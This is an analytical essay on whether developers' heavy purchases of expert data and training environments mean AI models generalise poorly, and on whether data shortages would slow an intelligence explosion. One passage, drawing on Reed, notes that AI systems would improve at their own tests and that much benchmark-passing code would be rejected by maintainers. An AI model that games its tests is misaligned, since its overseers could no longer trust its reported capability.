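Some people who expect rapid progress accept that current training is clumsy. They think it only has to last until AI systems can do AI research and work out how to make models learn efficiently. Patel finds it implausible that AI systems without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. He also argues from what developers buy. A developer doesn't need to teach a model to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides in order to automate a top AI researcher. Since developers pay for this training anyway, he infers that they expect models to keep generalising poorly.

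A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggested a simpler reason why OpenAI had hired people from Wall Street to produce financial data, which was that it probably wanted to sell specialised models to high-paying customers soon. The commenter added that data from a much wider part of the economy would count against this explanation. Developers have since bought data from hundreds of occupations, which favours Patel by that test. But the test is a poor one, because a company that wants more customers would also buy data from more occupations. Lawyers, doctors and accountants all pay for software.

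A developer can sell office software while working to automate research. Revenue from consultants and banks helps pay for the enormous amounts of computing that research needs. A company that expected to automate AI research in 2028 would still need to stay in business and persuade investors until then.

Vendors' sales are also a poor guide to what developers teach their models. Greenblatt describes how a developer could train a model to do AI research by giving it tasks that a program can score, such as training a tiny language model on eight chips. He also suggests planting a subtle bug in a training recipe and rewarding the model for finding it. He says companies are presumably doing some of this already. A developer's own researchers know how to build such tasks, and their salaries do not appear in any vendor's revenue. Few developers employ hospital doctors or commercial lawyers, so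 they have to look outside for that expertise. Even a developer that cared only about automating research could therefore spend most of its outside budget on office skills.

It would help to know how many tasks of each kind developers use in training, including those they build themselves. If nearly all their effort went into office work and very little into research tasks, that would strongly support Patel's reading. No developer has published figures like these.

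### What the companies themselves expect

Patel infers what developers believe from what they buy. Their spending forecasts are more direct evidence, and some have leaked. In October 2025, ForkLog's *Office AI*, drawing on The Information, reported that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion that year on experts and environments, and $8 billion a year by 2030. This plan supports Patel better than any quarterly contract does, because a company that expected its models to learn office work unaided by 2028 would be unlikely to budget eight times as much for teaching them in 2030.

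The increase looks smaller beside OpenAI's other plans. The Decoder reports that the company expected its revenue to rise from $13 billion in 2025 to $200 billion in 2030. Spending on experts and environments would fall as a share of revenue, from almost 8% to 4%. Running the models for customers could cost more than $150 billion by 2030, about 19 times the data budget.

An earlier forecast showed the opposite trend. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*, OpenAI expected to pay $500 million for training data in the year of the forecast, but only $200 million a year towards the end of the decade. The article suggests that the company might have been planning to train more on AI-generated data. This forecast must be the older one, because it assumes 2025 revenue of $4 billion, less than a third of the amount The Decoder reports.

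OpenAI's projection for roughly the same date rose fortyfold, from $200 million to $8 billion. The two figures may not cover the same things, since the older one may have been mostly for licensing text and was made when environments were hardly a business. But a change this large leaves little confidence in the assumption that developers know their own prospects. Someone applying Patel's reasoning to the older forecast would have concluded that OpenAI expected to need little help from experts by 2029, and would have concluded the opposite a year or so later.

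The people building these systems also disagree. In November 2026, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, and Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI that surpasses every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. His view suits a business that sells training tasks, but he still saw about a 20% chance of an outcome that could make the business obsolete within about two years, and he had evidently thought it worth starting.

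ForkLog reports that in 2025 the data vendor Labelbox expected pay for the best experts to reach $150 to $250 an hour within eighteen months. Only about a tenth of its contractors earned more than $120 an hour at the time. Mercor, another vendor, has told investors that AI startups and large companies outside the industry will bring in more of its revenue than model developers by 2028, and that the developers' share will be below a third by 2030, according to 茄子.

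Developers could spend more on Mercor's experts even as their share of its revenue falls, because a smaller share of a larger total can be more money. If developers supplied 91% of revenue in June 2026, as they did over the half-year, they were paying Mercor about $1.8 billion a year. A third of revenue would equal that amount if Mercor's total reached $5.5 billion. Reaching that total by mid-2030 would take growth of 29% a year, much slower than Mercor's growth so far. If Mercor grew faster than that, a third of its revenue would be more than developers pay now. 茄子's article gives no revenue forecast for 2030, so we can't tell from the share alone whether Mercor expects developers' spending to rise or fall.

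Mercor sells its other customers evaluation and training on their own procedures, which is close to the laboratory-by-laboratory teaching that Patel considers uneconomic. If Mercor's forecast is right and this is its main business by 2028, companies will still be paying to teach models things that a new employee would pick up in a few months. That would be better evidence for Patel than what developers spend on Excel tasks. But this is only a sales forecast, and Mercor has a good reason to tell investors that it will depend less on a handful of AI companies. Some of the money would also pay for testing rather than teaching.

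### The pipeline as a learner

One reader replied to Patel's December essay by asking what is supposed to do the learning. Even if an individual model learns poorly, the reader argued, the company that trains it can still learn. It finds out what its models can't do, builds environments for the missing skills, trains on them, and releases a better model. The reader imagines AI systems running this process. They would study records of failed work, talk to customers, identify a missing skill, and put the equivalent of thousands of engineers to work on environments for it.

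Such a system could need far more practice than a person and still learn in less time. Suppose a person needs 500 hours of practice to handle insurance claims well, and the system needs 1,000 times as much. If 20,000 copies shared those 500,000 hours, each would practice for 25 hours. The system would finish practicing in about a day, while the person would need about three months of full-time work. Building the environments and training the model would add to the system's time.

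The reader concedes that this works only for skills that many copies of a model can practise at once, and gives winning a war as an exception. In his June essay, Patel argues that the same limit partly explains why models have improved more slowly at using ordinary computer programs than at coding. A thousand agents can't all rehearse the same purchase on Amazon's website without Amazon blocking them, so developers have to build copies of the site first. There is no equivalent site to copy for building a business or winning an election. The result may take years to appear, and nobody can go back and change one decision to see whether it mattered.

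For the skills that the pipeline can teach, payments to experts are a running cost and don't show that models aren't learning. Patel would say that a system that needs new training built for every skill isn't learning as people do. He would be right, but a developer that could build the training cheaply enough would not mind. What matters is therefore how much it costs to add one more skill, and whether that cost is falling. It could fall because AI systems do more of the building, as they already do in coding. It could also fall because a model that has practised many different skills needs less practice for the next one, and might eventually need only a few examples.

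This would take a long time to show up in total spending. Suppose the first new skill costs $20 million to teach. In one scenario every later skill also costs $20 million, and in the other each costs 1% less than the one before.

| Skills taught | Total if the cost stays the same | Total if each costs 1% less | Cost of the latest skill in the second case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | $2 billion | $1.3 billion | $7.4 million |
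| 500 | $10 billion | $2 billion | $133,000 |
| 1,000 | $20 billion | $2 billion | under $1,000 |

After 100 skills, both developers have spent more than a billion dollars, and an outsider who didn't know how many skills they had taught could not tell the two apart. But the second developer is close to the point where new skills cost almost nothing. The steady 1% is an invented figure, and costs could just as well level off once the only skills left are ones that nobody can practise in parallel.

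In his 2025 post, Greenblatt saw no particular reason to expect a threshold beyond which models build their own environments, and thought any such effect would probably grow gradually. He also expected better ways of producing data to carry over less well than other research advances to models several years later. By August 2026, he was more optimistic that practice in one field helps in others. He told Patel that training environments are probably very different from real use, but that models do well anyway. He also found it hard to name any kind of work, even work that is difficult to check, in which Anthropic's Mythos wasn't far better than GPT-4.

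Patel was less sure. He recalled a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when users give it long ones. Patel argued that if models don't generalise from short jobs to long ones, they are unlikely to generalise from office tasks to building a company, though he admitted he might be reading too much into the remark. Bigger models and better graders also contributed to the progress Greenblatt describes, so that progress doesn't by itself show that training on one skill improves others.

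A second reader of the December essay proposed testing directly whether models trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster once they are in use, without further training. A developer could train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of environment with the same total computing, then give each copy a program it had never seen and count the attempts it needed. If the copy with the most varied training learned fastest, purchased environments would be teaching models how to learn, and Patel's dilemma would no longer hold.

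### How Patel's own view changed

By June 2026 Patel had moved some way towards that reader's view. He still doubted that training in environments would generalise to everything, and he asked what would happen if developers spent a trillion dollars on environments instead of billions. But he now said that the purchased training makes a model competent enough to do real work, where it could begin to learn from experience. He thought models might be learning this way by the end of 2027, with users rating a week's work and the developer training the underlying model on whatever had gone well. The previous December, he had thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years.

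In August, Patel still gave expert data most of the credit for AI's progress, but he wrote that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that progress could speed up enormously once AI systems match human researchers, perhaps with six years of progress happening in one. They still disagreed about how well skills learned in fields where results can be checked would carry over to something like running Google. Greenblatt replied that the skills didn't have to carry over perfectly, because systems that were outstanding only at research, chip design and robotics would transform the world.

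By 13 November, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expected superintelligence by 2030. He wrote that earlier in the year he would have said it was at least the better part of a decade away. He attributes the change to three months of debates and to AI's progress in fields where answers can be checked. He still thinks models lack some learning abilities, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he repeats that this makes them less productive at work. Meanwhile, the purchases he had once seen as a reason for doubt had grown much larger.

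## Would automated AI research end the need for bought data?

Patel now expects AI systems to take over much of the work of building AI. If they do, they might find ways to train with little human data, and today's spending on experts would prove temporary. Or a shortage of data might hold them back. The fullest published argument on this question is a September 2026 Forethought article by Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve itself. Davidson doubts that a data shortage would be severe enough to stop AI from speeding up its own improvement. But he thinks data could well delay the start of automated research, which developers have not yet reached.

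### Three phases and three kinds of shortage

Davidson expects AI progress to pass through three rough phases. In the first, developers keep scaling up until AI systems match people at AI research. In the second, a software intelligence explosion, those systems improve AI faster and faster on roughly the same computers. In the third, which he calls broad deployment, AI learns the thousands of particular jobs in the wider economy. In any phase, a developer could lack quantity (more of the data it already has), quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) or coverage (skills its data doesn't show).

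| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automating AI research | Already reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs | Already reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs | Plausible bottleneck if skills learned in RL transfer poorly |
| Software intelligence explosion | Not significant | Harder to improve once it passes the best human level | Human-written material loses value as AI invents new techniques |
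| Broad deployment | No separate verdict | No separate verdict | AI learns from about as few examples as people do, so the delay is short |

He would be surprised if data shortages made the explosion take more than twice as long. He guesses that in competitive industries AI would then automate most work within a year. He is confident about the quantity of data because software progress means getting the same capability from less computing and less data. Researchers can also reuse the same data across experiments, so running more experiments doesn't require more data.

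Today's purchases fit these kinds fairly well. An order for another 50,000 coding tasks at the same difficulty adds quantity. Harder coding tasks and experts' worked solutions add quality. A copy of Salesforce or Excel with tasks inside it mostly adds coverage, because the web has plenty of finished spreadsheets but few records of people making them. Some purchases fit two kinds. Davidson uses step-by-step records of building a financial model as an example of coverage. But his example of rising quality is OpenAI's Project Mercury, which reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build such models.

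Developers made all of these purchases before automating their research, so the spending is evidence about the phase in which Davidson himself finds bottlenecks plausible. He worries mainly that the data available in that phase won't cover all the skills research requires. Developers have abundant data on coding but little that demonstrates research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. If practice on one kind of research task doesn't help much with others, they may have to make data for most parts of a researcher's job, by recording researchers' screens or building environments for each part.

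Some vendors already describe this kind of shortage. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments that train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. He said in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (July 2026) that the work needs experts in attacking AI systems and that there are "only so many" of the best ones to hire. McIntyre has a commercial interest because he sells these environments, but a shortage of experts is plausible in such a narrow field.

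Evidence since then suggests that data has not slowed the automation of research much so far. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August (cited in Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). After METR assessed in November how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that the speedup was much larger than he had realised and was growing faster. But developers were buying data heavily throughout those months, so their progress doesn't show what would have happened without it.

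Some of today's purchases do not help automate AI research. Tasks for lawyers and accountants teach skills that Davidson expects AI to acquire after the intelligence explosion, when it would need far fewer examples. Developers are buying these tasks early and at a high price, because their current training methods need so many examples.

### The human-quality ceiling

Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best material that developers can readily get from human experts or from things people have built. Until now, every improvement in data has brought it closer to this ceiling. Filtering removes web pages far below it. Hiring bankers instead of crowd workers produces data closer to it, and so does an environment in which a model has to rebuild a complicated program that engineers have already written. In each case, the knowledge already existed and the developer only had to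 extract it.

Once a model is better than every human expert in a field such as law, its developer can't improve it by buying experts' worked answers. The model has to produce better examples than any it has seen, which it can do by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual. The developer then trains the next model to reach the same answer quickly. If a quick attempt at a research problem almost never succeeds, but an attempt with 100 times as much thinking succeeds half the time, each good example takes as much computing as 200 quick attempts.

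So vendors' sales could collapse at this point even if good data had become more expensive than ever, because developers would pay for it through their computing bills, as they already do in part. Transformer mentions guesses that producing data takes about 20% of developers' computing, which would come to billions of dollars at each company.

Some human work could continue after models surpass human experts. Setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, and Davidson notes that experts already build environments around tasks they couldn't do themselves. A model's successful attempt at such a task is better than any demonstration a person could have sold. This works for proofs and programs, but it is less clear how a lawyer could recognise a legal strategy better than any a lawyer would think of, unless somebody tried it in court.

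*From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites evidence that models plateau or get worse when naively trained over and over on their own output, though several more careful methods have worked. It also notes that wherever a good enough simulator exists, developers can get more data by adding computing power. This helps with chess, software and perhaps chip design more than with courtroom work.

Davidson suggests a way to check how much the ceiling matters. Bought data has been approaching it for some time in several fields, so if the effect is large, progress in those fields should already be slowing. He thinks it plausible that progress hasn't slowed. Software engineering is probably the best test, since skilled professionals produce so much of its data, and the length of software tasks that models can complete is still doubling every few months. But a computer can check most of those tasks, and the ceiling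 should matter least for tasks like that.

### Techniques that no human has written about

The second limit is how much automation would speed up AI research itself. Davidson says the explosion starts when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Together they would supply much more research labour than either alone, perhaps up to ten times as much. If labour and computing each account for half of software progress, ten times the labour would make software progress about three times as fast (the square root of ten). Overall AI progress, which also depends on hardware, would go about twice as fast.

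At that point, AI systems would differ from people in being fast, numerous and extremely well read, but they would probably still need many more examples to learn something new. Today's language models, for example, understand the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of them, because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs about it.

An AI system that invented a replacement for the Transformer would have no such library to learn from. It might match human researchers on the techniques it inherited but fall behind them on the ones it had discovered. Davidson calls this the paradigm tax. AI systems could write up each discovery for their successors, but a model that needs millions of examples won't learn a technique from a handful of papers, so they would also have to generate many varied examples of the technique in use. With current methods, models trained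 only on model-written material often learn less than models trained on a mixture that includes some human work. A company could avoid this problem by staying with familiar techniques, but it would then miss the better ones.

Vendors couldn't help with this, because no outside expert would know the technique either. The company's own researchers might be able to, since people learn from few examples. After a month with the technique, a researcher could write explanations and demonstrate good experiments that the models couldn't yet produce. Human data might then be more valuable than ever before, but the company would get it from salaried employees instead of buying it from vendors.

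Davidson expects the problem to disappear as training methods improve. Eventually, AI should be better than people at mastering new techniques, because it could read everything about them at once and practise across thousands of copies, while human researchers would have had little time to gain experience with them.

One reader of the article on Forethought's newsletter thought the problem might do more than slow progress. The reader argued that AI would have to learn research taste from few examples to keep up as the field changes, so a real explosion might be difficult or impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Davidson's notes answer a similar objection. He thinks people would keep doing the parts of research for which little data exists. Without them, he thinks, AI systems would rely on constant checking and very long thinking, which would slow them down but leave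 them level with human researchers overall. The disagreement is about whether AI must learn efficiently before an explosion can happen or could gain that ability through one.

It is hard to find evidence that fast learning is coming. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, writes that it isn't clear training has become much more data-efficient over the last few years, and that developers have mostly broadened and improved the data. Davidson concedes this for models trained from scratch, and relies more on models learning within a session, synthetic data and entirely new methods. He also treats people as proof that learning from little data is possible. The LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* weakens that proof a little by arguing that teenagers don't learn to drive in thirty hours, because they are fine-tuned on driving after some two decades of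 prior learning. Even so, two decades of human experience contain far less text than a model's training run.

### Is the handicap the same at every stage?

Davidson's conclusion that a lack of human data would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it depends on the assumption that later stages would not be slowed more than earlier ones. Suppose that without any data problem AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If the lack of human data makes everything take 50% longer, the two stages take six months and six weeks, so the later stage still takes a quarter as long as the earlier one. Davidson sees no reason why the later stage should be slowed more, since human experts are missing from both.

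The arithmetic is right as long as the handicap is constant. To cancel the acceleration in this example, the handicap would have to grow fourfold between the stages, which seems a lot, but the example assumes a very strong acceleration. Chan and colleagues measure the strength of the acceleration by the returns to research effort, or r. When r is above 1, the automated workforce grows fast enough to more than offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements, and progress speeds up. When r is below 1, progress fades. A simple version of the model shows how much the handicap would have to grow to cancel the acceleration at a given r.

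1. Let S be the efficiency of AI software and R the total research effort so far, with S = R^r. Each doubling of R then doubles S r times.
2. Doubling S takes extra effort in proportion to R, which equals S^(1/r).
3. The automated workforce grows in step with S, so the time needed is proportional to S^(1/r) ÷ S, or S^(1/r − 1).
4. Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

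Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Growth of the handicap per doubling that would cancel the acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 89% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 79% | 26% |
| 1.9 | 72% | 39% |

An r of 1.2 doesn't leave much room, and the handicap from new techniques would probably grow for a while. The first techniques that AI systems invent will resemble the ones people have written about, so much of the human library will still be useful. Later techniques will have less and less to do with it. If the handicap rose from 10% to 50% over three doublings, it would grow by about 11% each time, almost enough to hold progress at a constant speed if r is 1.2. The handicap would stop growing once the human library was useless, so an explosion could still follow, but later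 than Davidson's example suggests.

Davidson points out that the opposite is also possible. Data may have been getting steadily harder to improve as it approaches the human level, in which case the past trend already includes that growing difficulty. Above that level the difficulty would stop growing, and progress would accelerate more than the trend implies. He leans towards a single jump in difficulty, though, because extracting knowledge is so different from creating it.

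A more serious problem is that researchers estimate r from past progress, when developers could draw on people's knowledge. In the pretraining experiment by Patel and Han, about two thirds of the gain, measured in doublings, came from better text. Suppose r is 1.5 on past data, and that above the ceiling each doubling of effort on data brings only half as many doublings of efficiency as before. Then r falls to 1.5 × (1/3 + 1/3), or 1.0, and progress no longer accelerates. Davidson assumes instead that each improvement takes a fixed multiple of the effort it took before, which leaves r unchanged. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

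Davidson did apply the harsher reasoning to a similar problem. Some algorithms work well only in very large training runs, so researchers might not have found them if computing power hadn't been growing. In September he wrote that if progress would have been half as fast without that growth, the estimate of r should be halved too, which could block an explosion. By late November, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, he had decided that the effect is probably small, because AI companies likely measure algorithmic progress every few months, and computing power doesn't grow much in between. That reply doesn't obviously work for data, because if a gain came from experts' knowledge, measuring it more often doesn't remove their contribution.

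Others doubt that progress would accelerate even with plenty of data. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) calculate that accounting for limited computing power cuts the returns by about two-thirds, to below 1. They propose experiments to isolate the role of data. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Ege Erdil told Patel in November that the evidence doesn't justify high confidence in an explosion with fixed computing power and a roughly fixed supply of real data. Kokotajlo replied that AI's inefficiency with data would "melt away" once research sped up.

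If the sceptics are right, Davidson's argument about data could still be correct but would matter less. Without an explosion, AI would improve roughly as fast as developers add computing and data, and they would keep buying data for much longer.

### Skills that only the world can teach

Even an explosion in AI research might leave AI without the knowledge to do most other work. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives the fullest version of this view. Reed wrote it in May, before Davidson's article, and argues that more efficient learning won't help if there is nothing to learn from. For most jobs, the internet contains commentary and advice but no record of anybody doing the work. Coding is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he writes, meaning that startups don't publish their fundraising step by step as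 programmers publish code.

Reed's example is the card game Dominion. Fans have written a lot of strategy advice, and Claude can produce more of it, but Claude isn't very good at the game. Reed thinks simulation won't fill such gaps because the simulator's makers would already have to know how the world responds. Data on how customers react to a new product, for instance, doesn't exist until somebody offers the product. He adds that AI systems shut in a data centre couldn't tell whether they were improving at work they had never done. They would get better at their own tests, and he cites a finding that software maintainers would reject nearly half of the code changes that pass automatic grading on one popular benchmark.

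Davidson replies that critics confuse a trained model with the method that trained it. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method worked for both games. The Transformer was first used for text and is now also used for images, sound and robots. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, yet it also lets people learn string theory. He proposes that AI companies develop a learning method on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones, such as a computer game, specialised accounting software and an old government IT system. If the method works on those, he would trust it to work for physical tasks too.

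Reed doubts that anyone could choose the best learning method without a realistic range of problems to test it on. But the range of digital problems is already very wide, and Davidson's test would allow some real-world tasks. Reed and Davidson might learn a good deal from a small version of the test today. If a new training method let models master an unfamiliar program from a few examples, developers would have much less reason to buy 500 tasks for every program.

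Ryan Greenblatt made a related argument to Patel in August. He imagines training a model in a huge number of different environments where it has to work out the situation as it goes, resources are limited, and mistakes set it back. If that model were sent to the chipmaker TSMC, it would know little at first about how the engineers there work, but it would learn on the job. Patel objected that really smart people aren't much use in fields they don't know. A brilliant graduate he put in charge of negotiating with Iran, for example, wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt answered that most fields are fairly shallow, he thinks, so someone good at picking up new ones would do a pretty good job after some time to train and talk to people.

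On this account, the model still needs data from TSMC, but it gathers it by working there, and nobody has to write training tasks in advance. So Reed and Greenblatt agree that AI must gather data in the real world, but disagree about how long that would take. Reed told Transformer that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would need months of recordings, the first attempt to use them would fail, and such delays would add years. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, take a position between the two. They write that data could hold up progress in some fields more than others, and that biology may have to rely on slow and expensive experiments while AI research gets quick feedback from a computer.

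Davidson's own plan for deployment would require buying a lot of data. He suggests that 1,000 people in each occupation record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would give AI more than 300 years of experience. At 170 working hours a month, that is 680,000 hours per occupation. If people agreed to be filmed doing their normal jobs for an extra $10 an hour, each occupation would cost $6.8 million, and 1,000 occupations would cost $6.8 billion. That is about the whole data industry's revenue in 2025, by a middling estimate. But this would be a one-time expense, the money would go to ordinary workers and their employers, and there would be little need for people to write rubrics.

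Employers might refuse, since a company whose advantage lies in what its staff know has little reason to share that knowledge with an AI company that also serves its competitors. Davidson thinks AI companies could pay enough to change most employers' minds, or could train a model for one customer's use only. But he admits that bargaining can fail even when everyone would gain from a deal.

1. A bread company, a butter company and a cheese company each earn $1 a year.
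2. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9.
3. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the company that held out is now the scarce one and takes $4. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, where they used to have $2.
4. No two companies therefore want to sell without the other. Even when all three sell, at least one gets $3 or less and would do better by holding out.

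If real industries worked like this, AI companies might spend far more on data after automating research than they do today. The high price would come from data owners' bargaining power and wouldn't mean that AI still learned poorly. Reed also expects data owners to gain power and thinks Europe, with its long industrial history, should take advantage of this.

### Better environments are already part of the trend

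Unlike the arguments so far, Greenblatt's 2025 post for Redwood Research is about the years before AI does the research. He doubted the popular prediction that AI would leap ahead as soon as developers replaced their poor environments with good ones, because developers had been improving their environments all along. Those improvements probably produced a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so a forecast that extrapolates the trend already includes more of them.

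A steady trend can consist of many separate advances that each feel enormous to the people working on them. Greenblatt counts perhaps two advances in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend: deep learning at scale, and possibly the large-scale pretraining of language models. The others were part of the steady trend. Even an improvement that made training four times as efficient would equal only about half a year of ordinary progress.

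He expects the benefit from AI systems that build environments to arrive gradually too. If a developer suddenly put much more effort into environments, it would have to divert that effort from other work that was nearly as useful, so the net gain would be smaller than it looked. This is a reason to doubt that data scarcity would end suddenly, with capabilities jumping once models learn to write their own tasks.

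The same reasoning counts against a sudden stall, although Greenblatt was mainly arguing against a leap. If good experts became hard to find, developers would move money and researchers to the next best options, such as filtering, better algorithms or more computing per task. Suppose environments account for a quarter of each year's progress and stop improving altogether. Progress would fall by a quarter at first, but the loss would shrink once the people who had built environments moved to other useful work.

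That protection works only while the alternatives are nearly as good. Filtering, expert answers and copies of existing software all draw on what people already know, so the human-quality ceiling could affect several of them together. Greenblatt himself warned that advances could peter out, and that the trend has depended on exponentially growing effort. A gradual slowdown in which every substitute gets a little worse would fit his argument better than a sudden stop.

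His forecast has turned out somewhat low. He extrapolated the trend to predict that in three years, models would complete half of the checkable tasks that take a professional a month. GPT-5 could complete half of the tasks that take 2 hours 17 minutes, so his forecast implied that this task length would double about every six months and reach 27 hours around spring 2027. METR measured 27 hours in November 2026, though on a new set of tasks. Spending on environments rose steeply over that period, so better environments may have contributed more than he expected. But AI systems were also speeding up developers' research, and the two effects are hard to separate.
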